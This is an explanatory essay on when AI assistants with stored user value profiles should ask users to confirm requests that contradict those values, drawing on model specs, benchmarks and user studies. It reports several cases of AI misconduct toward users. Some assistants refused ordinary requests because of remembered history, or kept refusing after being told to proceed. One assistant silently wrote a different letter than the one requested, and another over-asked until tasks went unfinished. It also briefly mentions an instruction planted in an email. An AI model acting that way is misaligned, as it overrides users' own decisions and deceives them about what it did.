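# When AI assistants should ask users to confirm an apparent change of values

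## Why a request that contradicts a user's stated values is hard to read

Many AI assistants now keep information about a user from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT has a memory feature, for example, and some assistants let users write standing instructions, such as no meat in recipes, British spelling, or trains rather than planes. Users then don't have to repeat their preferences, and the assistant can notice when a request conflicts with something they said before.

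A *value profile* is the set of values or rules that a user has told an assistant to treat as lasting. An assistant can also guess at a user's values, for example from a year of grocery orders, but it should give those guesses less weight than what the user has stated.

Suppose a user called Dana has a value profile that includes the line "put animal welfare before price". Dana types "just get the cheapest eggs", and the cheapest eggs in the shop come from caged hens. Or suppose Dana types "cancel tonight's £5,000 gift to the animal sanctuary", when another donor has offered to match the gift and the offer expires at midnight. Both requests go against the profile, and Dana gives no reason for either. The eggs hardly matter, and Dana can buy different ones next week. But the gift is a lot of money, and the matching funds can't be recovered after midnight.

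Each of Dana's requests is an *apparent change*, meaning a later request that contradicts the value profile, whatever its cause. Dana may have lost a job and decided that the household budget now comes first, or may have learned something bad about how the sanctuary treats its animals. Dana may be making an exception because thirty people are coming to breakfast and money is short this week. Dana may be tired and cross after looking at a bank statement, and may regret the request by morning. Dana may also be joking, or testing what the assistant remembers. Or the request may have come from someone else. A flatmate may have picked up the tablet, or the assistant may have read an email in which a stranger planted the sentence about cancelling the gift.

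For the assistant's decision, these causes fall into two groups. A *genuine update* is an apparent change that the user means and would still endorse on reflection. A *lapse* is an apparent change that the user would, on reflection, wish the assistant had not acted on. The breakfast for thirty is a genuine update for these eggs only, so the profile should stay as it is. Jokes, tests and forged messages count as lapses. The word fits a forged message badly, but Dana would still wish the assistant had not acted on it. The definition of a lapse assumes that Dana has a considered view to return to once the tiredness or temper has passed. Some philosophers doubt that people always have one, and where Dana has none, there may be no right answer for the assistant to find.

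One message often cannot separate the two groups because Dana would type the same five words in nearly all of these situations. People rarely give reasons to a program that buys their groceries. The "just" in "just get the cheapest eggs" could express impatience, or a considered decision that Dana doesn't want to discuss. The profile is not much more informative, since Dana wrote one line on some earlier day, perhaps thinking of meat and not of eggs or donations. Even a perfect understanding of the request would not show whether the preference will last. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) uses "present intent" for the direction that a user's current instruction expresses, and adds that it need not be a stable preference.

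### What the assistant can do

The assistant has four options. It can do what Dana asked without comment, do it and mention that the profile pointed the other way, ask Dana to confirm the apparent change of values, or hold to the earlier value, either by refusing openly or by quietly doing something else.

| Option | If Dana meant it | If it was a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Dana keeps the £5,000 | The sanctuary gets neither the gift nor the matching funds tonight |
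| Comply and say so | Dana keeps the £5,000 and has a short notice to read | Dana can restore the gift, but only by reading the notice before midnight |
| Ask | Dana has to answer, and may give up on the request | Dana may withdraw the request, or may confirm it anyway |
| Hold to the earlier value | £5,000 leaves Dana's account against Dana's instruction | The gift goes through, with its matching funds |

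An assistant can ask two kinds of question about a request. A *clarifying question* asks for missing information, such as whether Dana wants six eggs or twelve. A *confirmation question* asks whether the user means a request that is already clear: "Your profile puts animal welfare before price. Do you still want the cheapest?" Both take Dana a little time, but the confirmation question also expresses doubt about a clear instruction, which can be insulting. Someone trying to save a pound on eggs after losing their job may not want to be reminded of principles they can no longer afford to follow. Findings about clarifying questions therefore apply only partly to confirmation questions.

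The assistant can make two mistakes. It can act on a lapse, and Dana wakes up to find the gift cancelled. Dana can still send £5,000 the next day, but without the matching funds. Or it can question someone who meant the request. With the eggs, that mistake wastes a few seconds and causes some irritation. With the gift, it could do much more harm and even decide the outcome, because Dana may send the message, put the phone away and never see the question. The assistant then has to choose at midnight between cancelling without an answer and letting the gift go through.

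Asking doesn't reliably prevent the first error either, because people sometimes confirm things without thinking. The *catch rate*, h, is the share of lapses that the user withdraws when asked. The *put-off rate*, d, is the share of genuine updates that the user abandons because the assistant asked. A good question has a high h and a low d. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning an answer before acting. If Dana would tap "yes" regardless, the assistant learns nothing from her answer, so the question has no such value. The *asking threshold* is the probability of a lapse above which asking is better than complying, and it should be lower for the gift than for the eggs if the assistant can expect an answer in time. People also respond less to a prompt when it is repeated, which is called *habituation*, so ten questions about eggs could leave Dana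 less attentive to the one about the gift.

### Whose word governs

The choice of option reflects a disagreement about authority. On one view, the present instruction decides and history is only context. The profile had authority only because Dana wrote it, and now Dana has said something else. If an old line in a profile could override its author, people would have to edit their records or argue with software before doing something ordinary and legal with their own money. They would also lose some freedom to change. Someone who stops being vegetarian shouldn't have to explain that to a shopping assistant.

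Yang argues for this view and calls violations of it *relational schema lock-in*. This occurs when an assistant lets its accumulated understanding of a user override the user's current instruction without the user's authorisation. The assistant gives too much weight to its picture of who the user has been. Yang compares this with sycophancy, the better-known tendency of language models to agree too readily, in which the assistant gives too much weight to what the user says now.

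For the first of three studies, Yang searched Reddit, Hacker News, app reviews and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, and collected 118 public reports about assistants and companion programs, including cases of this kind. One user asked an assistant for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant refused, listed the pictures the user had already tried that day, pointed out that there had been several "final" attempts before, and called it procrastination. In another report, an assistant refused an unrelated technical request because the user had earlier mentioned sleeping badly, and it kept refusing for that reason after the user told it to go ahead.

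The assistant may well have been right about the procrastination, and the user might even have agreed the next day. On the first view, the refusal is still objectionable because the user had never asked the assistant to police their working habits, and being right about a person doesn't entitle anyone to do that.

One argument against simply following the latest request is that users sometimes want an assistant to hold them to their own rules. Some people state a rule because they expect to be tempted later. A rule against late-night purchases is useless to them if the assistant drops it the first time they ask to buy something late at night. Dropping the rule on request overrides the choice the user made at a calmer moment. If respecting people's choices includes respecting their choice to limit themselves, the later instruction doesn't take priority just because it came later.

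In one case from Yang's collection, a programmer starting a project wanted to work out its architecture unaided and told an assistant not to hand over finished code. Later the programmer asked for a complete class, a self-contained block of code. The assistant declined because of the earlier instruction, and the programmer was delighted. Yang doesn't count this as lock-in because the programmer had explicitly authorised the assistant to maintain a lasting rule.

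This is a single story, and the people who post such stories are self-selected. A programmer with the same rule and a new deadline might have been furious. Yang is clear that the reports show that these things happen, but not how often. Still, the case refutes the claim that the latest instruction is always the one the user would want followed, since the programmer's pleasure afterwards is a very direct sign of a lapse.

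Both views leave the decision with the user. They differ over which of the user's two statements counts as the decision, so a lot depends on what kind of statement the profile contains. The programmer's rule was about the assistant's own conduct, and apart from stopping the assistant from volunteering finished code, it would have had little effect unless it still applied when the programmer asked for code. Dana's line, "Put animal welfare before price", is useful whenever Dana writes "get eggs" and leaves the choice to the assistant, even if it never overrides an explicit instruction. But it is a ranking, and rankings are for cases where two things conflict, as animal welfare and price do when Dana asks for the cheapest eggs. It seems fairest to read the line as guidance that Dana can set aside, and to require something more explicit, such as "even if I ask you to later", before an assistant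 treats a profile entry as overriding a later request.

Yang says the assistant should follow the present instruction but may, given the user's history, check whether they intend the change. Yang would keep such checks for decisions whose stakes warrant them, partly because participants in a later experiment completed fewer tasks when the assistant paused to ask. This compromise suits Dana better than it suits the programmer, because someone who made a rule against their own temptation gains little from an assistant that offers to lift it as soon as they seem tempted.

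### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Two large AI companies have published documents on how their models should behave, and both are relevant to Dana's requests. OpenAI issued the current version of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models which take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values, beyond their specific instructions.

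The Spec ranks instructions by their source, in a chain of command. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, gives the order as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. Within a rank, explicit instructions override implicit ones, and after that later instructions override earlier ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with its predecessor and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. If the tie-breaking rule is also unchanged, Dana gets the cheapest eggs, because both statements are explicit and come from the user, and the request is the later one. The sentence that a stranger planted in an email would rank last, as untrusted text.

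*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the guidance on memory added in the October version. Preferences that a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. This protects users from an assistant's guesses, but it doesn't settle Dana's case, because Dana stated the value outright. The more useful guidance here is that a model should not store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. An assistant that follows it would buy the cheap eggs and leave Dana's profile unchanged.

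Cornelißen reports that OpenAI also tells its models to state their assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or costly. The example is an agent that pays ordinary bills automatically but asks before paying one with changed bank details. It also suggests that a model shouldn't ask too often. By the same reasoning, an assistant would buy the eggs without asking but ask about the £5,000.

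According to Mowshowitz, GPT also has a broader instruction to check when it expects that a person might not endorse a request on reflection. OpenAI gives the example of an angry email that the sender might come to regret. The model can help the user think again, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as the user's decision. That rules out holding back Dana's cancellation merely because Dana will probably regret it. The instruction is less useful for deciding when to ask, because "might not endorse" would apply to a great many requests. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and teach little about hard cases, and the angry email and the changed bank details do seem easy.

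Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, takes a different approach. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favors good judgment over strict rules, and it lists things for Claude to weigh when someone asks for help. These include the person's immediate desires, which Claude should interpret "neither too literally nor too liberally", and their background desiderata, the unstated standards that an answer should meet. For example, a programmer who asks for a repair probably doesn't want the code in a new language. Dana's first request may therefore involve no contradiction. Perhaps Dana wants the cheapest eggs *that meet the usual standard* and thought the standard too obvious to mention, but the request to cancel the gift can't be explained this way.

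Two further items on the list, autonomy and wellbeing, favor different responses. Under autonomy, Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions within their own life. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns and should then try to fix it the user's way. In Dana's case, that means voicing any concerns and complying. Under wellbeing, Claude should give weight to the user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. That gives Claude a reason to speak up before the matching funds expire, but not to overrule Dana.

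Askell and colleagues write in the constitution that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", and they reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help. An unnecessary confirmation question is a mild form of the same excessive caution. Askell and colleagues also worry about what a model learns from a narrow rule. A model trained always to recommend professional help when people discuss emotions, even where that doesn't serve the person, might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule to confirm every departure from a value profile could plausibly teach the same lesson. An assistant that asks selectively avoids this, but it needs a way to judge beforehand how likely the user is to regret the request.

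## Estimating how likely a contradiction is to be a lapse

An assistant can estimate how likely a contradiction is to be a lapse by starting from the *base rate*, the share of all apparent changes that are lapses, and adjusting for what it knows about the particular request. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this adjustment using the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more often a piece of evidence appears with lapses than with genuine updates.

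Nobody seems to have measured either number for requests like Dana's, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose 10% of apparent changes are lapses, so that 1,000 apparent changes include 100 lapses and 900 genuine updates. Dana asks to cancel the gift a few minutes after typing something furious about a bank statement. If an outburst like that comes before 40% of lapses and 10% of genuine updates, it is four times as common before lapses. Among the 1,000 changes, it comes before 40 lapses and 90 genuine updates, so the probability that Dana's request is a lapse rises from 10% to 40/130, or 31%.

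Suppose instead that Dana adds "I've thought about this". If people write something of the kind in 4% of lapses and 20% of genuine updates, it is a fifth as common in lapses. That gives 4 lapses and 180 genuine updates, and the probability falls to 2%. In general, for a base rate p and a likelihood ratio L:

P(lapse | evidence) = pL / (pL + 1 − p)

On these numbers, Dana probably means even the angry request. The lack of a statement like "I've thought about this" is also weak evidence of a lapse. If 96% of lapses and 80% of genuine updates come without one, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and the probability of a lapse rises only from 10% to 12%. An assistant that treated every such request as suspicious would be overreacting, since most people who have thought a change through don't say so.

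An assistant can combine signals by multiplying their ratios only if the signals are independent. An angry message and a request sent at 2 a.m. might each be four times as common in lapses. Multiplying gives a ratio of 16, which raises a 10% probability of a lapse to 64%. But if people who are up at 2 a.m. with a bank statement are nearly always angry, the hour adds little information beyond the anger, and the probability is closer to 31%.

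The base rate of lapses may also differ by type of request. Lapses could be rarer among cancelled gifts than among grocery orders, because people think harder about large sums, or more common, because large sums upset them.

### What the assistant can look at

Researchers have tested several possible signals, mostly for whether a model can read them or whether using them helps a memory system keep up with a user. To estimate a likelihood ratio, they would need to test whether a signal predicts that a person will regret the request.

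The most obvious sign that a contradiction is deliberate is that the user mentions the earlier value. If Dana writes "I know I said welfare first, but money is tight", she has remembered the rule and set it aside. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps a model when the user plainly states a change. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Life events changed some of the users' preferences, and the users mentioned the events but didn't state the new preferences. The model then had to pick which of five replies suited the user's current preferences. On 200 of these questions, with only the relevant conversations to read, GPT-6 Astra was right 27% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. A sentence that described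 the new preference without naming it helped almost as much.

So models use an explicit statement, but this doesn't show that people who make one are less likely to regret the request. A furious person can also give reasons ("they'll only waste it"). It seems sensible to give more weight to a reason that refers to lasting circumstances, such as a lost job, than to one that mainly expresses a mood.

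The reasons people give can at least show that a reversal was deliberate. In *DRACULA* (2026), people chose which steps an AI research assistant should take in preparing a report, and chose again five months later. Their two sets of choices overlapped only moderately, with an F1 score of 0.672 (1 is a perfect match). One person dropped a step because they were now "interested in solutions, not new insights". Another had first asked for a definition of fall detection with an audience in mind, but no longer wanted it. Consistency ranged from 0.434 for one user to 0.945 for another. A reversal is therefore less surprising from some people than from others, but even a surprising one isn't necessarily a lapse.

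The assistant can also consider how firmly the user stated the value. A rule that Dana has repeated five times, with reasons, is better evidence of a settled view than one line typed while setting up an account. To use that difference, the assistant has to store more than the statement itself. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, built a memory system that records each belief about a user together with the evidence for it, the situations it covers, and whether it is still active. With such a record, a request for oat milk "for this delivery only" doesn't carry over to later orders. The system did better than other memory systems on two benchmarks. However, *HabitusMem* attributes the improvement in answering questions to choosing records that suit the request, so the result doesn't show how much the extra information in each record contributes.

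The longer ago Dana wrote the line, the more likely a contradiction should be a genuine update rather than a lapse, because Dana has had more chances to change. Dana's behaviour since then can also help to distinguish the two. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhang and Zeng, 2025) compares a user's average over recent turns with a slower-moving long-run average, and treats a large gap between them as a sign that the preference has shifted. If Dana has bought the cheapest of everything for three weeks, cheap eggs fit the pattern. But the method covers only conversational style, such as tone, length and formality, and may not carry over to values. It also can't help with something Dana does once, like cancelling a large gift.

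An assistant can use phrases such as "just this week" and "from now on" to decide what to do with the user's profile, but they are weaker evidence of whether a request is a lapse. A one-off request can be a considered exception or a moment of temper, and it can have permanent effects, as when a user cancels tonight's gift. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed 1,554 sustained patterns of interest in real user activity and found that about 1% were short-lived spikes. It recommends treating such spikes as episodes unless later behaviour reinforces them. The 1% is not a base rate for lapses, because people don't necessarily regret a brief interest.

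Sometimes the user's situation explains the request. If Dana has mentioned losing a job, a real change of values is more plausible, though not certain. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described a new experience they had planned, listed six preferences that it might affect, and rated those preferences before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. By that measure, most events left even the preferences people had expected to change roughly where they were. These events were planned, though, and a sudden job loss could have a much larger effect.

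Other signals are plausible but have little research behind them. They include the time of day, swearing, typing errors, and a sudden change in writing style that suggests someone else is using the tablet. An assistant could give these modest likelihood ratios, perhaps 1.5 or 2, until researchers measure them.

### Values that still hold but don't apply

Dana still cares about animals, but the breakfast for thirty is a reason to set that concern aside once. An assistant that doesn't recognise such reasons will mistake ordinary exceptions for possible lapses.

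In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested whether models can tell when a preference applies. They built 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair share a stored preference and a request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. In one pair, a user at a market stall wants help choosing a coffee, and their stored preference is to drink only single-origin coffee poured by hand. In the first situation, the user has plenty of credit on a wristband, so the hand-poured coffee is the right answer. In the second, the credit covers only coffee from the self-serve urn.

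Eight models were tested on pairs of situations, one where a user's preference applied and one where it didn't. When choosing from four ready-made replies, the best model, Claude Opus 5, chose suitably in both situations for 66.4% of pairs. When the models wrote their own answers, they got both situations right in only 3.6% to 18.3% of the scored pairs, and in 71% to 92% of pairs they applied the preference both times. For example, Claude Opus 5 picked the cheaper coffee from the list, but its own answer began "Skip the urn" and sent the user to another shop. A stricter prompt, which told models that a preference can be true without applying, raised GPT-6 Astra's share of fully correct pairs from 17.9% to 26.8%. In the multiple-choice version, the same prompt made seven of the eight models less likely to use the preference where it did apply.

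Language models wrote these situations and graded the written answers, but the pairs look sound, because two human annotators who checked a sample of 200 agreed almost perfectly on when the preference should apply. Dana's request is easier in one respect, because Dana said which eggs to buy, while the coffee drinker left the choice open. Still, a model that can't accept the urn coffee may also fail to infer that Dana chose cheap eggs because they're for thirty breakfasts.

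People also change what they want because of what they learn along the way. *ACCORD* (2026) is a benchmark in which models shop and book travel for simulated users. Some of these users want something that isn't available and have to settle for second best. Others form a preference only when the assistant mentions a feature they hadn't known about. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of five models, met all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. In the shopping tasks, no model scored above 0.30 out of 1 on preferences that formed midway, while all scored at least 0.70 on requirements the user hadn't mentioned yet. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

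The equivalent for Dana would be discovering that free-range eggs now cost £6 a box. An assistant should check what the user has just seen before counting a contradiction as a possible lapse, since a price or an empty shelf may fully explain the contradiction.

The *ACCORD* experiments also included a prompt that made models state, before every step, whether they had unresolved uncertainty about the user's preferences. The prompt didn't consistently improve results. Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that it finished only 22.5% of the travel tasks, down from 95.7%. Telling a model to consider its uncertainty evidently doesn't give it a good estimate of that uncertainty.

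### Models that cling to old values

A model's estimate will also be off if the model favours whatever the user said first. All 25 models in the main test by Li and colleagues did this to some degree. When they chose a wrong reply, it was the one that fitted the user's old preference 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, studied the same error in a simpler setting. They gave models a text in which one variable, such as a meal preference, changes repeatedly, and asked for its current value. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, made 333 errors in one test, and in 331 of them it gave an old value of the right variable. Stronger models can handle more changes. With 256 earlier values in the text, GPT-4o gave an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Some frontier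 models still struggled with long, complicated histories. On warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both got all 40 right when they could read the current state from a snapshot.

At least in the smaller models, the new information was still present. When Qwen and Llama answered with an old value, a simple classifier applied to their internal activity gave the current value a probability of more than 80% on average. The models failed to select that value, and their attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier parts of a text, favoured the old ones.

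When Guo and colleagues moved a mention of the old value closer to the question, Qwen's rate of old-value answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%, even though the mention described the value as historical. GPT-4o never answered with the old value in either arrangement. Placing a user's value profile right beside each new request may similarly make an assistant more likely to use old values, at least if it runs on a weaker model.

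A strong model might give too much weight to the older of Dana's two statements, even though it will easily see which came later, and so overestimate how likely the newer one is to be a mistake. A developer could check for this with little effort by asking the model for the estimate twice, once with the profile line before the conversation and once with it after, and comparing the results.

### A system that decides when to ask

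*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes a memory system that combines several of these signals to decide how a contradictory message should affect the stored record of a user. One of its options is to ask the user.

A small language model first extracts any preference from each message, along with its scope (everything, or one area of life), its timescale (permanent or for now), a confidence level and its source. About seven in ten messages contain no preference, so the model also has to learn when to extract nothing.

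The system keeps what it learns in three layers. The stable layer holds lasting values, the contextual layer holds preferences tied to a project or setting, and the transient layer holds the goals of the current session. Entries lose weight at different rates unless something confirms them. Leaving aside a learned adjustment, a stable entry keeps 91% of its weight after nine days, a contextual entry 41% and a transient entry 1%. The system overwrites a stable entry only after the user makes two confident statements in separate sessions, or three in one session, so one remark about eggs would not overwrite Dana's entry about animal welfare.

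A second component, the gate, then compares the new message with the system's running picture of the user and gives a probability to each of six actions:

- keep the existing belief
- add a new one
- narrow an existing belief to a particular setting
- revise it outright
- quarantine the new claim, which means storing it where it can't affect replies and dropping it after 14 days if nothing supports it
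- ask the user

Asking is one of the actions the gate can choose, but general uncertainty triggers the question. The system measures this uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 when one action is certain and 1.79 when all six are equally likely. It asks when entropy exceeds 1.24, roughly the uncertainty of an even split between three or four actions. Hossain and colleagues chose that threshold so that the system would ask at most once in twelve interactions.

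This is a sensible way to limit questions, but it doesn't quite fit Dana's case. The gate's output may be uncertain between narrowing the welfare rule and revising it. That uncertainty matters for the profile but not for tonight's shopping, because Dana gets the cheap eggs either way. The trigger also doesn't depend on the stakes, so the same level of uncertainty produces a question whether the decision involves eggs or £5,000.

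In tests on generated conversations, the system asked at a rate of 7.8%, within its budget. Its precision was 0.79, meaning 79% of its questions came at points labeled as needing one. Its recall was 0.70, meaning it asked at 70% of the points with that label. A simpler system treats each new statement as replacing the old one and asks when its confidence is low. It asked about the same number of questions but timed them less accurately, with a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.47.

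Without the questions, the share of genuine updates that the system's replies respected fell from 83.5% to 79.9%, or by about five of the 132 in the test. Merging the three layers into one lowered the share more, by 5.4 points. Much of the benefit therefore comes from sorting statements by how long they should last, which the system can do without asking the user, although it misjudged the timescale of a preference about a fifth of the time.

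The precision figure means that 79% of the questions came at points where the evidence was ambiguous, not that 79% of the users who received a question had lapsed. The benchmark's harmless mistakes are sarcasm, typing errors and weak hints, and don't include a fit of temper over a bank statement.

The data are also synthetic. Language models wrote the conversations, and the program that directed them supplied the labels. Independent annotators agreed with those labels on 83.6% of 720 events, but Hossain and colleagues had sampled the six actions equally, and a real user wouldn't produce that mix. They also studied 40 real people for two to three weeks. Those participants labelled their preferences as genuine, temporary, context-specific or incorrect, but didn't say whether they would have welcomed a question. The precision and recall of questions put to real users therefore remain unknown.

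### Why most flags will be false

Suppose an assistant has a detector that catches 80% of lapses and wrongly flags only 10% of genuine updates. That would be a good detector, with a likelihood ratio of 8 for each flag. How often its flags are right still depends on how common lapses are. In every 1,000 apparent changes:

| Lapses | Lapses flagged | Genuine updates flagged | Share of flags that are lapses |
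|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |

If 2% of apparent changes are lapses, six out of every seven flags are for users who meant what they said. The detector is equally accurate in all three rows, but in the last row genuine updates outnumber lapses by so much that wrongly flagging a small fraction of them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

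A stricter detector raises fewer false flags but misses more lapses. At the same base rate, one that flags only 2% of genuine updates and catches half of the lapses would produce about 20 false flags and 10 true ones. Most of its flags would still be false, and it would miss ten people who would have wanted to be stopped.

The same arithmetic applies to the system built by Hossain and colleagues. Their figures imply that about 9% of the test interactions called for a question, and that the system asked needlessly in about 1.8% of the others. If only 1% of a real user's messages called for a question and the system otherwise performed as well, about 28% of its questions would be warranted, rather than the 79% measured in the test. A developer who used the published precision as a forecast would greatly underestimate the share of needless questions.

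Most people who are asked to confirm a request will therefore have meant it, unless lapses are much more common than these examples assume. The question's effect on them matters at least as much as its benefit to the few who lapsed.

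## What one confirmation question does to the person asked

An assistant asks a confirmation question to find out what a user intends, but the question can also change that intention. Suppose Dana tells the assistant to cancel her £5,000 gift, and the assistant replies, "Your profile puts animal welfare first. Do you still want to cancel?" Dana says no, and the assistant can't tell from that answer why she changed her mind. If she was angry about a bank statement and the question gave her time to calm down, the assistant has caught a lapse. If she needed the money for rent and the question made her feel too guilty to keep it, the assistant has talked her out of something she meant.

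A confirmation question can catch a lapse, which counts towards the catch rate, h, or put Dana off a genuine update, which counts towards the put-off rate, d. Some people drop a request unprompted, so measuring d requires a comparison group that gets no question.

A company that runs an assistant can easily count how many people back out after a question, but that figure mixes the two rates. If p is the share of lapses among the requests that the assistant asks about:

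share who back out = ph + (1 − p)d

Suppose an assistant asks 1,000 people, 100 of whom have lapsed, and 120 back out. If 75 of those 120 had lapsed and 45 hadn't, the catch rate would be 75% and the put-off rate 5%, an excellent result. If 12 had lapsed and 108 hadn't, both rates would be 12%, and the question would have discouraged people regardless of what they meant. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to find out later which requests people regretted. Nobody seems to have done that for requests that contradict a value profile, so the evidence has to come from experiments on similar situations.

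### Six replies to the same reversal

Yang's third study comes closest to Dana's situation, because its participants committed to one course and then reversed it. Yang recruited 360 US adults who had used an AI chat tool before and asked them to manage an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. Each participant ranked their three best reasons for backing the company. They then worked with an AI assistant on a letter urging six other investors to join, and sent it.

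Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All 360 participants then chose to pull out completely. Most (287) signed a statement saying their funding priorities had changed, and the other 73 signed one saying they now doubted the company. The participants told the assistant to write a letter cancelling the investment.

Yang randomly assigned each participant to one of six scripts for the assistant's replies, with 57 to 62 people per script. At the end, participants said whether they now wanted to cancel the investment or only suspend it until more funding arrived.

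| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation letter | Ended up preferring suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| Offered its view and let the participant decline to hear it | 60.7% | 57.4% |
| Reopened the decision, citing the participant's own top reason | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Reopened the decision without citing anything specific | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Openly resisted, citing their shared history | 59.6% | 59.6% |
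| Wrote a suspension letter instead, without saying so | 11.7% | 70.0% |

The second row is what Yang calls the consent condition. The assistant asked participants whether they wanted to hear its view or go straight ahead, and gave advice only if they wanted it. This is the closest of the six to a confirmation question, although it offers an opinion and doesn't ask whether the participant means the request.

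Asking permission in this way lowered the share who sent the letter by almost 28 percentage points, about as much as open resistance did. A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Yang excluded 125 people who took part during a technical incident, but including them hardly changes the result.

Some of the drop may come from the extra effort. The compliant assistant wrote a letter immediately, while an assistant that asked or objected wrote nothing until the participant repeated the instruction, and some people may not have bothered. Pressing a button marked "yes, cancel" would take Dana less effort and might deter fewer people.

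Participants also felt challenged. On a seven-point scale of how much the assistant questioned their decision, the compliant assistant averaged 2.5, while those in the consent condition and the three open-resistance conditions averaged between 4.0 and 5.0. Participants also thought these assistants were trying harder to change their minds. So even a polite offer of advice, which people were free to decline, came across as doubt about their decision.

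The experiment is good evidence that asking stops some people from acting, but much weaker evidence that the offer changes what they want. In the consent condition, 57.4% ended up preferring suspension, compared with 43.3% when the assistant simply complied. With about 60 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly −4 to +32 points, which includes zero.

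In the consent condition, 37 people chose to hear the assistant's view and 24 continued without hearing it. Of those who listened, 67.6% ended up preferring suspension, compared with 41.7% of those who didn't. The 41.7% is close to the 43.3% in the compliant group, but this isn't enough to conclude that the question itself was harmless and that only the advice influenced people.

But the participants sorted themselves into these two groups. Someone who already felt uneasy about cancelling had more reason to want a second opinion, and was also more likely to end up preferring suspension whatever the assistant said. The people who went ahead without asking were probably already surer of themselves. A fair comparison for them would be the surest members of the compliant group, and nobody knows how many of those changed their minds. To measure the effect of the advice, Yang would have had to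 give it to a random half of the people who asked for it.

The figures also can't show which changes of mind were good. In the compliant group, 53 of 60 people sent the cancellation and 26 of 60 ended up preferring suspension, so at least 19 people, nearly a third of the group, must have cancelled and then said they would rather have suspended. That many apparent lapses seems like a strong case for asking.

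However, the company didn't exist, nobody's own money was at risk, and participants gave their final view in the same session. All 360 had chosen to withdraw, which suggests that the story led them to that decision, and people may easily abandon a decision they were led to. No later event showed whether cancelling was wise, so it is unclear whether the question mostly stopped people who would have regretted cancelling.

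The last row of the table covers the assistant that quietly held to the earlier position and wrote a suspension letter instead of the cancellation letter people had asked for. Three quarters of that group sent it, and 11 of those 45 people still said at the end that they wanted to cancel. Participants rated this assistant about as low as the compliant one on how much it questioned their decision, so most seem not to have experienced the switch as interference. When the assistant asked a question or objected openly, fewer people sent a letter, but every letter they sent was a cancellation.

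### Less checking after a question

A question can also affect how carefully people look at what the assistant does next. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or renting a flat. Half received the assistant's recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences, and the recommendation then followed their answers.

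Each participant saw one sound recommendation and two that broke a requirement in the written brief. In the smart-lock task, the lock had to be installed within a week. One flawed recommendation let participants install the lock themselves, as they wanted, but delivery would take two weeks.

People who had answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant than people who had answered none (5.3 out of 7, against 4.9) and felt it understood their needs better. They spent less time reading its recommendations, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81, and felt less need to double-check them. They accepted 52% of the flawed recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group.

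They also accepted more of the sound recommendations, 76% compared with 61%. Acceptance rose by a similar amount for sound and flawed recommendations, so the questions seem to have made people more willing to accept whatever came next without making them better at judging it. Their general trust in the assistant didn't differ detectably. They named the planted flaw less often, in 30% of cases compared with 38%, but that difference could be due to chance.

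Participants were more likely to miss an error when it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of the recommendations with such errors, compared with 43% when the error concerned the topic it had not asked about. They also named the error less often, 23% of the time compared with 37%.

Zheng and colleagues suggest two explanations. Answering a question may make that part of the task feel settled, and a recommendation that matches someone's stated preference may look well thought out. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every recommendation matched the answers the participant had just given.

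The increase in satisfaction probably doesn't carry over to confirmation questions. Those participants were supplying information the assistant lacked and could see it improve the result, and they rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. A confirmation question asks Dana to repeat something she has already said, and if she answers yes, the result is no better than if the assistant hadn't asked. Yang's participants felt that the assistant was questioning them, and their reaction is probably a better guide to how people respond to confirmation questions.

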